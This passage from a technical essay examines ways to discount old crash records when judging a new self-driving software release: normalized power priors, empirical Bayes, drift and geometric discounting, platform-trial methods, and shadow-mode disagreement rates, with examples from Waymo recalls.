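| 12 | 0.24 | 68% | 99% |

The release with four crashes passes. With five, the chance that it is worse than the benchmark would be about 5.5%, slightly too high to pass. The method therefore gives more protection than full pooling, but nine crashes lower the average discount only from 0.50 to 0.42.

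### Leaving out the constant

Ibrahim and Chen's original version with an unknown a0 did not divide by C(a0). C(a0) changes with a0, so it doesn't cancel as constants usually do in Bayesian calculations. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* explains that without this division, the result depends on how the analyst writes the likelihood. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant should not change the result, but the power prior raises that constant to the power a0, which favours some discounts over others.

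The effect can be extreme for crash counts. The likelihood of the old record is (50λ)^40 · e^(−50λ) / 40!, and many analysts would drop the factor 50^40/40! because it doesn't involve λ. They might also state λ per 100 million miles, as US road death statistics do. These choices should not matter, yet without C(a0) they produce completely different discounts from the same crashes:

| How the analyst writes the old likelihood | Average a0 without C(a0) | Average a0 with C(a0) |
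|---|---|---|
| Full Poisson formula | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Constant dropped, λ per million miles | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Constant dropped, λ per 100 million miles | 0.99 | 0.53 |

In practice, leaving out the constant often leads to too little borrowing. Neelon and O'Malley (2010), who combined two studies of care in children's clinics, found that the power prior without the constant excludes the old data in all but extreme cases.

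Including the constant can also rule out some values of a0. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Han, Ye and Wang, 2022) shows that C(a0) can be infinite when the initial prior does not integrate to one. In one of the paper's examples, with ten old observations from a normal distribution and a common choice of initial prior, a0 could not go below 0.1 however badly the old and new data disagreed. The Jeffreys prior for crash counts also does not integrate to one, but here C(a0) is infinite only when a0 is zero, so every positive a0 remains available.

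### What happens with more data

In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) proved that a0 does not approach 1 as matching data accumulate, for normal data and, approximately, for data with two possible outcomes. If the prior for a0 is Beta(p, q) and the new data match the old perfectly, the posterior can at best become Beta(p + ½, q). A uniform prior, for example, becomes at best Beta(1.5, 1), with an average of only 0.6.

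Their example uses two trials of fidaxomicin, a drug for *C. difficile* infection. The outcome occurred in 70.9% of 302 patients on the drug in the earlier trial and 71.5% of 270 in the later one. Despite this close match, the posterior for a0 hardly differed from the uniform prior.

Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, extended the result to a family of models that includes Poisson counts. Suppose the old and new records grow in proportion, with r times as much old data as new, and their observed rates stay equal. The posterior for a0 then approaches a distribution proportional to

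π(a0) · √(r·a0 / (r·a0 + 1))

The invented fleet has ten times as many old miles as new ones, so r is 10. With a uniform prior, this distribution has an average of 0.53, the same as after four crashes. Multiplying the fleet's miles by a thousand, with the same ratio and rates, would add no information about a0.

Pawel and colleagues suggest an intuitive explanation for this. The discount depends on how much data sets differ from one another, so each data set counts as one observation. One old record and one new record provide only two observations, however many miles each contains.

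By contrast, Shen and colleagues proved that if the observed rates differ by a fixed amount while both records grow, all of the posterior probability for a0 moves to zero, even if the difference is too small to matter in practice. Neelon and O'Malley had already warned that with large data sets the method may discount much more than analysts want, and suggested considering a fixed a0 based on expert opinion instead.

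Reznik argues that only one of these two behaviours is a fault. If the old and new rates differ, the best exponent for prediction also falls towards zero as the old record grows, but the effective miles do not. Failing to reach 1 when the rates are identical does reduce predictive accuracy. By Reznik's formula, using an exponent of 0.53 when 1 would be best loses about 0.08 nats. This loss is small, and for a safety claim the error is in the cautious direction.

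Reznik's defence is convincing about the direction in which a0 moves, but less so about how far. Pawel and colleagues give a formula for the posterior of a0 when the new data are extremely precise. If the old estimate is three of its own standard errors from the new one, this posterior peaks at about 0.11, close to Reznik's optimum of 0.10. But it has a long tail and a mean of about 0.31, so the analysis can borrow considerably more than is best. If the new release is more dangerous than the old one, borrowing too much makes it look safer than it is.

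### Other ways to let the data choose

Empirical Bayes picks the single value of a0 that makes the new data most probable, instead of averaging over many values. Gravestock and Held (2017), in *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes*, developed this for several past studies, with a separate exponent for each. Unlike the normalized power prior, empirical Bayes can pool past data in full, and readily does so. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* applies the method to a trial in children, using earlier data in which 12 of 40 adults responded to treatment. The analysis counts the adults in full if 9 to 16 of 40 children respond.

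The invented fleet has a similar plateau. Empirical Bayes sets a0 to 1 when the new release has two to six crashes, and to about 0.1 when it has seven. With six crashes, the new miles alone give a 53% chance that the release is worse than the benchmark, but full pooling reduces this to 0.5%. A method that ignores the uncertainty in a0 is therefore a poor choice for a safety claim based on a few crashes.

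Other methods keep a prior for a0 but choose it more carefully instead of defaulting to a uniform one. Shen and colleagues ask the analyst to name the largest tolerable difference between the old and new data. They then find the beta prior that best achieves both heavy borrowing when there is no difference and light borrowing when the difference is at that limit. A safety team could choose the prior this way before a release goes out.

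Macrì Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor*, use Bayes factors to compare many beta priors with the uniform prior. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the observed data. They calculate it for the real data and for many simulated data sets, then choose a prior that does well on both. In a melanoma trial, with an earlier trial as the old data, they selected Beta(5, 0.5), which strongly favours borrowing and reduced the standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect from 0.267 under the uniform prior to 0.243. But the method uses the new data twice, first to help select the prior and then in the analysis itself, so a developer couldn't fix the prior before seeing the new release's crashes.

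*PPD-CPP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a0 from how well the old data predict individual new observations. In a toxicity test that counted the offspring of small water animals, the method borrowed from an earlier control group with an a0 of 0.55. When the new sample is small, borrowing becomes nearly all-or-nothing, with a higher chance of borrowing everything.

Their proofs cover normally distributed data, and the method would need changes to work on crash counts. It measures how often a simulated observation is at least as probable as a real one, with one half meaning agreement and values near 1 meaning conflict. Almost every mile has no crash, so nearly every comparison would be a tie between zero and zero. Ties count towards 1, so the method would indicate a conflict even between two identical fleets.

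### Too few crashes to correct the discount

A better rule for choosing a0 can't supply information that the new crash count lacks. If the earlier rate was 0.8 crashes per million miles, a release with the same rate has a 45% chance of no crashes in its first million miles, and one with double the rate has a 20% chance. A crash-free first million miles therefore favours an unchanged rate over a doubled one by only 2.2 to 1. Under the normalized power prior with a uniform prior on a0, this result moves the mean of a0 by less than 0.01.

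Even if the old rate were known exactly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 11 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Over that distance, a release with the doubled rate would have about 18 crashes, compared with about nine at the old rate. Detecting a 50% increase, enough to reach the benchmark of 1.2, would take about 40 million miles, and the new release in the example has driven only five million.

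Typical results at five million miles are also weak evidence. A release with the doubled rate would average eight crashes. If it had exactly eight, the average a0 would fall from 0.50 to 0.47, whereas Reznik's formula gives 0.04 as the best exponent for a doubled rate.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior for a0. In a simulation with Poisson counts, the method of Macrì Demartino and colleagues selected Beta(5.5, 0.5) when old and new data agreed closely and Beta(1.5, 5.5) when they differed most. The next table applies both priors to the invented fleet.

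| Prior for a0 | Prior average | Chance worse than the benchmark, 4 crashes | Chance worse than the benchmark, 9 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.5, 5.5) | 0.21 | 7.6% | 50% |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 3.3% | 29% |
| Beta(5.5, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Even the release with four crashes fails under the sceptical prior, while the release with nine passes under the favourable one. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of prior, and it would be misleading to report that "the data chose the discount". Ohigashi and colleagues call the posterior for the exponent a natural summary of how much an analysis borrowed. It is still worth reporting for a new release, but next to the prior, so that readers can see how little the crashes changed it.

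Giving each of the five past releases its own unknown exponent would make this worse, because it would mean estimating five discounts from the same four new crashes.

### Sparse events in medicine

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) describes events so rare that a relevant group of patients may have none within a reasonable time. It cites a 2017 method that used a MAP prior to bring in outside data. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis of a few small trials* notes that small trials often have no events in at least one group. With some standard methods, the analyst must then add an arbitrary number to the zeros, which can distort the estimates.

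Borrowing makes such estimates more stable. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) models serious side effects as Poisson counts across several studies. Separate analyses of each patient group gave very wide intervals for groups with little follow-up and an implausibly extreme estimate for a group with no events. A model that clusters similar groups narrowed the intervals, most for the smallest groups, and moved the extreme estimates towards the rest. This helps if the group with no events was merely lucky, but its own data can't show whether it was lucky or really had a lower rate. The improvement therefore depends on the assumption that similar groups have similar rates.

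In initial checks reported in *Interval estimation of the overall treatment effect in a meta-analysis of a few small studies with zero events*, more informative priors reduced the bias in the estimated variation between studies, but the coverage of the 95% intervals remained a problem when events were very rare. *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing of external control data* warns that estimates can be worse when a trial has too few current patients to reveal a discrepancy with past studies.

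### Using minor events to estimate the gap

A possible remedy is to compare releases on more frequent events, such as minor contacts or hard braking. Suppose the invented fleet has 8 minor contacts and 400 hard-braking events per million miles, and that neither rate changes with the new release.

| Event | Old count | New count | 95% range for the change in its rate | Miles needed to detect a doubling |
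|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | 40 | 4 | −64% to +180% | 11 million |
| Minor contacts | 400 | 40 | −28% to +38% | 1.1 million |
| Hard braking | 20,000 | 2,000 | −4% to +5% | 23,000 |

Minor events could therefore reveal a large change within days or weeks. An analyst who uses them should carry over the estimated gap between the releases to the crash analysis, not the exponent calculated from the minor events. A 10% higher rate of serious crashes would justify an exponent of about 0.73 on the old crash record. The same 10% gap in hard braking gives an exponent of about 0.005 by the same formula, because there are 500 times as many events. Applying that exponent to the crashes would discard nearly all the old miles because of a modest difference.

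The commensurate prior offers a way to carry over the gap. Let u be the standard deviation of the difference between the change in the log crash rate and the change in the log rate of the minor event. If the two always change by the same proportion, u is zero. The prior standard deviation for the gap in crash rates is then

s = √(u² + v²)

where v is the standard error of the measured change in minor events, about 0.17 for contacts and 0.02 for hard braking. The developer in the example can make the safety claim only if s is below about 0.25. With contacts, u must be below about 0.19, so the analyst must be 95% sure that the crash rate will end up between 31% lower and 44% higher than the contacts alone would predict. With hard braking, the limit on u is about 0.25. More data on minor events reduces v but leaves u unchanged.

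The remedy thus replaces a judgement about a0 with a judgement about u. This is an improvement in one respect, because a developer can study u over many releases, while the discount concerns a single new release. But checking u still requires serious crashes. With about eight crashes per release, chance alone gives the change in the log crash rate between two releases a standard deviation of about 0.5. Separating a u of 0.19 from that much noise would take several hundred release changes.

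There are also reasons to doubt that u is small, especially for hard braking. A developer may adjust the software to brake more gently for comfort, which would reduce hard braking without making crashes less likely. Software that fails to notice a hazard may not brake at all. Waymo's two recalls were for driving past stopped school buses and entering construction zones at speed, and a count of hard braking could easily have missed both faults. Minor contacts seem more relevant because they are at least collisions, but many happen at low speed in car parks or traffic queues and may have different causes from serious crashes.

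This suggests using minor events asymmetrically. A clear rise in contacts is a good reason to borrow less from old releases, or to stop and investigate, even before a serious crash. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence and should not increase borrowing beyond a limit the safety team set before the release. Comparing how two releases act on the same inputs, for example in shadow mode, could help set that limit without waiting for collisions.

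## Should the discount grow with the number of releases elapsed?

Since a few crashes are not enough to estimate the discount, a developer could base it on age, so that miles count for less with each later release. This simple rule is hard to manipulate because the developer can fix it before deployment, when nobody knows how many crashes the new release will have. A regulator would not need access to the software, only a list of releases with the miles and crashes for each, which Waymo does not yet publish.

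Medical regulators already accept giving older data less weight. *From priors to performance* quotes 2022 FDA guidance that allows a Bayesian analysis to include "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data".

Discounting by age assumes that differences between releases build up over time, whereas a MAP prior without a trend assumes that the order of the releases doesn't matter. If crash rates only fluctuate around a steady level, a release from two years ago is as informative as last month's, and discounting it for its age wastes evidence.

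### A constant factor or a random drift

The geometric form multiplies the weight of old miles by a constant δ at each new release. A release that is k steps old then has the exponent

a0k = δ^k

With δ = 0.8, the invented fleet's five past releases get weights of 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33, newest first. Together they provide about 27 million effective miles and 20 effective crashes. The rule removes nearly half of the old miles, but the new release's upper bound is 1.02, the same as under full pooling, because the rule gives more weight to the recent releases, which had the fewest crashes. If the order of the five crash counts were reversed, the bound would be 1.17.

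The release passes if the factor is above about 0.36. With the counts reversed, the factor would have to be above about 0.76, because keeping the early miles helps a fleet that is getting worse. Like any fixed discount, the geometric rule also doesn't depend on the new release's own results. At δ = 0.8, a release could have eight crashes in its 5 million miles, a rate one third above the benchmark, and still pass.

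The drift form starts from a model of how software changes. It assumes that the log crash rate takes a random step at each release, with mean zero and standard deviation w. After k releases the steps have a total variance of k·w². Converting this gap into a discount, as for a commensurate prior, gives

a0 = 1/(1 + y0·k·w²)

where y0 is the number of crashes in the old record. The next table applies both forms to a single record of 40 crashes. It uses w = 0.1, which allows each release to change the crash rate by between −18% and +22% (the 95% range), and a geometric factor with the same first step.

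| Releases elapsed | Drift form | Geometric form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The two forms diverge because drift adds the same variance at every release, while a geometric rule multiplies the variance. The old record alone gives the log rate a variance of 1/40, or 0.025. Drift adds 0.01 to this at each release. The geometric rule multiplies the total by 1.4 each time, so it also adds 0.01 at the first release but about 0.21 at the tenth. Such growth would be reasonable only if the tenth update could plausibly more than double the crash rate while the first could hardly change it by a fifth.

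As with a commensurate prior, each old mile counts for less as the old record grows, because more old data doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how later updates changed the rate. After five releases with w = 0.1, a record of 40 crashes counts as about 13 new ones, a discount of 0.33. A record of 400 crashes counts as only 19, a discount of 0.05.

When several past releases each have their own crashes, an analyst can find the correct total by working forward through the releases, adding each one's crashes and then discounting the accumulated record. For the invented fleet, this gives about 20 effective crashes. Calculating a separate drift discount for each release and adding up the results would give about 31, which is too high because the latest update separates all five old records from the new release at once, so their errors don't average out. With w = 0.1, working forward gives about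 27 million effective miles, almost the same as the geometric rule with δ = 0.8.

So the two forms can agree closely when every release adds new crashes. If each release has y crashes, the geometric rule's accumulated record settles at y/(1 − δ) effective crashes, and the discount then has the same effect as a drift with

w² = (1 − δ)²/(δ·y)

With eight crashes per release, δ = 0.8 corresponds to a w of about 0.08. With 80 crashes per release, the same drift would require δ = 0.5. A developer should therefore change its geometric factor as its fleet grows and use separate factors for serious crashes and minor contacts, adjustments that the drift form makes unnecessary.

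### Discount factors in forecasting

Forecasters have discounted old data by age for decades. West and Harrison set out the approach in a textbook on dynamic models, in which the quantity being forecast can change at every time step. The analyst has to specify how much it might change, which is the hardest part of the model to elicit, according to lecture notes from Durham University. The analyst can avoid this difficulty by choosing a discount factor δ and dividing the current variance by it at each step. In the same notes, the typical range for δ is 0.9 to 0.99.

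They also point out that when a forecast runs several steps ahead with no new data, repeated discounting makes the information decay exponentially, which is inconsistent with the underlying model. The usual solution is to calculate the added variance for the first step and use the same amount for each later step. For crash counts, this turns the geometric form into the drift form. The drift form is therefore the better choice when a long record is followed by many releases with few miles.

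Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, give the version for Poisson counts. If the rate has a Gamma(r, c) distribution after one period, its prior for the next is

Gamma(δ·r, δ·c)

The mean stays the same and the effective record shrinks. Repeating this step gives a release that is k steps old a weight of δ^k. This is the power prior with geometric exponents, except that the initial prior shrinks too. *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026), which uses a similar discount factor for journey times, traces its model to several earlier uses, including reliability growth testing, in which engineers track a product's failures as they improve it.

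McCarthy and Jensen (2014), in *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*, arrived at geometric weights by extending Ibrahim and Chen's power prior to observations in time order. They treat a rolling window as a special case, with a weight of one inside the window and zero outside. Financial researchers had used windows ranging from five to 30 years, which suggests how arbitrary that choice can be. On the monthly returns of 30 stock portfolios from 1926 to 2014, gradually decreasing weights predicted better than rolling windows.

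McCarthy and Jensen had 1,062 months of returns, and estimated the rate of decay by finding the value that best predicted each next observation. The invented fleet has five releases. The counts from the second release onward are only about 1.4 times as probable with δ = 0.8 as with no discount, and 1.6 times as probable with δ = 0.5. The crash record is therefore weak evidence of how fast old miles lose relevance, and a safety team would have to choose δ largely by judgement.

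### The Bayesian Time Machine

The closest medical precedent comes from platform trials, which test many treatments over several years against a shared control group. When a treatment is added late, researchers can compare its patients with controls who enrolled during the same period and with controls who enrolled earlier. The earlier controls received the same control treatment as the later ones, under the same protocol, but the disease or general care may have changed since.

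Saville, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *The Bayesian Time Machine*, proposed a model for this drift. It divides the trial into time intervals, counts backwards from the most recent, and gives each an effect αt on the outcome:

α1 = 0, α2 ~ Normal(0, 1/τ), αt ~ Normal(2αt−1 − αt−2, 1/τ)

τ is a precision, estimated along with the effects. The third expression makes each change between intervals resemble the neighbouring change, so the model follows a steady trend more readily than a plain random walk. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), the model borrows information from the whole trial when the data show little drift, and mainly from adjacent intervals when they show a lot.

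In a talk on the method, Saville (2023) described the simulations of a trial with five treatments and ten intervals of 100 patients each. In one design, the fifth treatment joined in the seventh interval, so only 68 of the 266 control patients enrolled during the same period as patients on that treatment. The control response rate stayed constant, rose steadily, or rose and then fell, with 10,000 simulated trials per scenario.

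Using only the 68 concurrent controls gave unbiased but imprecise estimates. Pooling all the controls worked best when there was no drift, but under steady upward drift its mean squared error was more than twice the Time Machine's. The Time Machine was nearly unbiased, and Saville puts its gain over concurrent controls at about 20% in both power and mean squared error. Saville and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce slightly more false positives, and say that analysts must fix the priors in advance and calibrate them to each trial.

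These results support discounting by age over both full pooling and ignoring earlier data, provided the drift is smooth. However, in PRINCIPLE, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments outside hospital, the model did not improve the analysis of budesonide, because the drift was too uncertain and there were too few useful earlier patients.

Abrupt changes are a bigger problem. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, adapted the Time Machine to continuous outcomes and tested it on gradual trends and sudden jumps. When the prior assumed very small changes between intervals, false positives increased as an upward trend became stronger. Allowing large changes generally limited false positives, but the model then borrowed less and did about as well as an ordinary regression that adjusts for time.

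The jumps caused the most trouble when they were irregularly spaced, because the model assumes similar drift throughout the trial. A fleet could have the same problem if its engineers choose w from a run of ordinary updates and then replace a major component. With w = 0.1, an update that raised the crash rate by half would be a four-standard-deviation step, which has almost no probability under the model.

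Driving also differs from a platform trial in that the effect of a new release is not shared across groups, so data from other releases cannot reveal it. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls with a common assumption* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Time Machine estimates the time trend from all the treatment groups. This works if the trend affects every group equally, as a new virus strain might. The driving equivalent would be a change in weather or traffic that affects every release on the road. During a staged rollout, two releases drive the same streets in the same weeks, which could help an analyst separate such effects from those of the software.

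### What counts as one release?

A discount that grows with each release treats a small patch the same as a rewritten planner (the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path). It also depends on which changes the developer gives a new version number. Tesla went from version 14.3.1 in April 2026 to 14.3.13 in October. If each number counts as a release and δ is 0.8, April's miles keep only 7% of their weight by October, but they keep all of it if version 14.3 counts as a single release.

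The next table applies δ = 0.8 to three ways of numbering the releases in the invented fleet's history. The miles and crashes are the same in each, and the fleet drives a negligible distance on the patches in the last row.

| Numbering | Effective miles | 95% upper bound | Most crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five past releases merged into one | 40 million | 1.04 | 10 |
| Five separate releases | 27 million | 1.02 | 8 |
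| Five separate releases, then five minor patches | 9 million | 1.22 | 3 |

The new release, with four crashes, passes under the first two numberings and fails under the third. A developer with a good record would therefore have a reason to save up small fixes and deploy them together, which could delay safety repairs. One with a bad record could issue extra patches to make its old crashes count for less. The age rule is hard to manipulate only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as a release.

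Calendar time is harder to manipulate than a count of releases. Outsiders could apply it to published mileage totals, and it reflects gradual changes in roads and traffic. But it would discount a year of driving on unchanged software and barely discount the miles driven the week before a major rewrite. Platform trials involve a similar choice. The Time Machine uses equal intervals of time, while one alternative that Bofill Roig and colleagues tested in 2024 starts a new period whenever a treatment enters or leaves the trial.

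The amount of code changed is also a poor guide to the size of the discount, because retraining a neural network may change how the vehicle drives without altering the surrounding code, and reorganising thousands of lines may not affect its driving.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how much can depend on a single release. The company's filing with NHTSA limits the fault to releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. A discount based only on age would treat the August release as one ordinary step. After a successful repair, it would also give miles driven in September more weight than those driven in July, although the repaired software should behave more like July's around school buses.

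It is now unclear whether the repair succeeded. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix...*. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished deploying the fix. The later period lasted almost a year and the earlier one about three months, so this doesn't prove that the fix failed. Still, a release described as a repair may not have restored the earlier behaviour, so the label alone is weak grounds for a light discount.

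A large change can also leave a fault in place. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. For this behaviour, miles from the older generation were still relevant to the newer one, although a rule based on version names might have discarded them.

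Giving each release its own discount, based on the size of the change, partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues' model allows this, and they suggest a smaller factor when the analyst expects an unusually large change. A safety team might use 0.95 for a minor patch, 0.8 for an ordinary update and 0.25 for a rewritten planner. If the invented fleet's new release had a rewritten planner, the effective miles would drop from 27 million to about 8 million and the upper bound would rise to 1.23, so the developer could not make the claim. In the drift form, a larger w for that step plays the same role. Both forms apply the extra discount to every mile driven before the rewrite, however recent.

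Chen and colleagues' method can also lower the factor automatically when new counts differ sharply from the forecast. They modelled visits to a news website, which gave them a new count every half minute. In a fleet, crashes would reveal a major change too late, so someone has to classify each release before deployment. An independent reviewer would reduce the developer's influence over the classification but would still have to predict the effects of a change from its description. A reviewer could easily have classed the update behind the school-bus fault as an ordinary one. Measured differences in behaviour could be used to check that judgement.

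## Should the discount follow measured differences in behaviour, such as shadow-mode disagreement?

A developer can measure how much an update changes the driving by giving the old and new software the same sensor data and counting how often their driving decisions differ. This requires no crashes, and the developer can do it before the new release controls a car. It also makes version numbers irrelevant, since a patch that changes nothing produces no disagreements. However, it is hard to convert a count of disagreements into a difference in crash rates.

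### Running two releases on the same inputs

In shadow mode, a candidate release runs on live sensor data in a car that a human or another system is driving. The computer records the candidate's decisions but does not send them to the steering or brakes. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with introducing the idea on mass-produced cars to select useful data. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), developed a version for safety testing, in which a virtual vehicle receives the real car's sensor data and makes its own decisions while a human or an earlier automated system drives. If the previous release drives, its decisions can be compared with the candidate's, as a discount based on behaviour would require.

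Log replay does the same with recorded data. *Process replay*, in the documentation of the driver-assistance developer comma.ai, describes a test that runs recorded drives through each part of the software and compares the outputs with a known good reference. *The Virtual World Helps Waymo Learn Advanced Real-World Driving Skills*, a page from the public education campaign Let's Talk Self-Driving, says Waymo's simulator can replay the company's real miles with each new software version. Replay can be as simple as running the software over a fixed recording, which researchers call open-loop testing. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes more complex, closed-loop forms, in which the software's choices move a simulated car, other road users react, and the computer generates new sensor data to match.

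The developer also has to define a disagreement. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compared the steering angles chosen by Tesla's Autopilot and by a separate neural network, and counted a disagreement when the difference exceeded a threshold. Waymax, a simulator from Waymo, measures the distance between a car's simulated and recorded positions. The comma.ai test is much stricter and looks for any change in output. A strict definition picks up thousands of trivial differences, while a loose one ignores small differences that may be important. A developer should count a run of different choices at one junction as a single disagreement, because otherwise one slow turn could produce dozens.

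There is some evidence that these comparisons find real problems. In *Arguing Machines*, the steering difference over one second predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether the human driver would take over from Autopilot within the next five seconds. But takeovers are rare. If the method were wrong 9.6% of the time whether or not a takeover was coming, and one second in 1,000 came shortly before a takeover, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to software for embodied agents such as robots. On average, shadow deployment found 17 cases of policy drift per run that isolated tests had missed, along with eight cases of unstable retrying. These results support using shadow mode to find faults, which is easier than estimating a crash rate.

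### What a disagreement rate can show

Suppose two releases behave identically except at disagreements. Let r be the number of disagreements per million miles, and q the chance that a disagreement leads to a crash that only the new release would have had. If p is the chance that it leads to a crash only the old release would have had, then

λ = λ0 − r·p + r·q ≤ λ0 + r·q

where λ0 is the old crash rate and λ the new one. The inequality ignores any crashes the new release avoids, so it can only overstate the new rate.

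No developer appears to have published a disagreement rate for two successive releases, so this example assumes one disagreement per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 per million miles. In the invented fleet, the old rate is 0.8 crashes per million miles, so a 10% rise would add 0.08. Excluding that rise requires q to be below 0.08/1,000, or 0.00008, which the disagreement rate alone can't establish. A developer who knew nothing about q would have to assume that every disagreement could cause a crash, and could then exclude a 10% rise only if the releases disagreed less than once in 12.5 million miles.

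The developer therefore has to resolve the disagreements by working out what would have happened if the new release had been driving. If n resolved disagreements include no new crash, the 95% upper bound on q is about 3/n. Getting this bound below 0.00008 takes about 37,500 resolved disagreements with no new crash, or about 59,300 with one.

At one disagreement per 1,000 miles, the developer would need 37.5 million miles of driving to find that many. The disagreement rate affects how many cases the developer must resolve, but not this distance. If the releases disagreed ten times as often, the developer would have to resolve ten times as many cases, but would find them in the same 37.5 million miles.

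The distance is still much shorter than crash counts alone would require. Even a developer who knew the old rate exactly would need roughly 800 million miles on the new release to have an 80% chance of excluding a 10% rise if the rate had not changed. Comparing both releases in the same situations takes fewer miles because they share most crashes, along with the chance variation in those crashes. The 50 million old miles would also be enough for the replay. According to Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020), the company was already simulating about 20 million miles a day, so computing power need not be an obstacle. But a release that is only slightly worse could easily fail. If it added 0.02 crashes per million miles, a rise of 2.5%, the chance of finding no new crash in 37.5 million miles would be 47%.

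The idea has a precedent in machine learning. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model against the old one. To compare their accuracy, a person needs to label only the examples on which the two versions' predictions differ, because on the rest they are both right or both wrong. Developers can also limit how many predictions may change, for example to 10%.

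Renggli and colleagues also address the reuse of test data, which is a problem for log replay too. A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use it, because they can adjust the next version to suit it. Measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, takes about 46,000 labels by the paper's basic method. Testing 32 models on the same data takes about 63,000 labels if the developers never see the results, and about 156,000 if they do. The same correction for 32 driving releases would raise the logs needed from 37.5 million miles to about 315 million, more than Waymo's whole driverless record. A developer could avoid this by using fresh logs for each release.

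Crashes that the new release avoids should not be counted towards r·p. The 40 old crashes are easy to replay, and if the new release avoided 10 of them, counting those would put r·p at 0.2 crashes per million miles. But many crashes depend on an unlucky coincidence of timing, so almost any change in driving would avoid some of them. The same change would turn some near misses into crashes, and these are hard to find among millions of ordinary miles. A developer who replays only the crashes will therefore tend to find that every update is an improvement.

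### Converting the limit into a discount

If the analyst treats 10% as the typical size of the gap between the releases, s in the commensurate prior is about 0.1. In the invented fleet, that is equivalent to a discount of about 0.71, and the developer can make the claim. This conversion is more cautious than the bound itself, because with s = 0.1 the prior's 95% range still includes a rise of 22%. If the analyst instead gave the rise only a 5% chance of exceeding 10%, s would be about 0.06 and the discount about 0.88.

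The bound could replace the discount. From the old record alone, the 95% upper bound on the old rate is 1.03. Adding 0.08 gives 1.11, which is below the benchmark of 1.2. To be 95% confident in both limits together, the developer could set each at 97.5%, which gives 1.18, still below the benchmark. The release would then pass before it had driven any miles, but this result depends completely on the comparison's assumptions about what would have happened after each disagreement being correct.

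A discount at least gives the new release's own crashes some influence. At 0.71 that influence is small, and even a release with nine crashes would be close to passing.

### After the first different decision

Shadow mode shows what the candidate release would have done first, but not how the situation would have continued. For example, the old release might wait at a junction where the candidate would have pulled out. A moment later, the real car is still waiting and approaching drivers have had no reason to brake, so the sensors no longer show what the candidate would have seen.

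Wang's thesis deals with this by giving each virtual vehicle a limited lifetime. The sensors detect objects relative to the real car, so the software must recalculate their positions once the virtual car moves elsewhere. From time to time the software discards the virtual car and starts another. This keeps the two cars close together, but it can hide a fault that builds up slowly, such as following the car ahead a little too closely for several minutes. To count such a fault, q would have to include everything that follows from a disagreement until the two releases would again be driving the same way.

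*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an August 2026 survey, describes a more general form of this problem. Open-loop tests evaluate software in situations that another driver got into, but on the road the software has to handle situations created by its own driving. A cautious old release might rarely end up between two lanes in heavy traffic, so its logs would contain few situations for testing how a less cautious successor drives there.

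The survey also points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. Two safe drivers might pass a parked van at slightly different speeds, and a tight enough threshold would count the difference as a disagreement. Software faults also differ enormously in importance. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A high disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a rate that falls from release to release may only mean that the developer is making smaller changes.

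Waymo's August 2025 release, which was later recalled, sometimes drove past a stopped school bus where earlier software would presumably have waited. Replay would have shown this disagreement if the logs contained enough school buses. But the fault caused no collisions, so a developer who checked only for crashes might have classed every such disagreement as harmless. It would make sense to count serious traffic violations as bad outcomes too.

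The construction-zone fault seems to have persisted through many releases. Comparing two releases can't reveal a fault they share, because both behave the same way. This is acceptable for setting a discount as long as the fleet keeps driving on the same kinds of road, because the old crash record already includes the effects of shared faults. Missing a shared fault becomes dangerous when the new release drives somewhere the old one rarely went.

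### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

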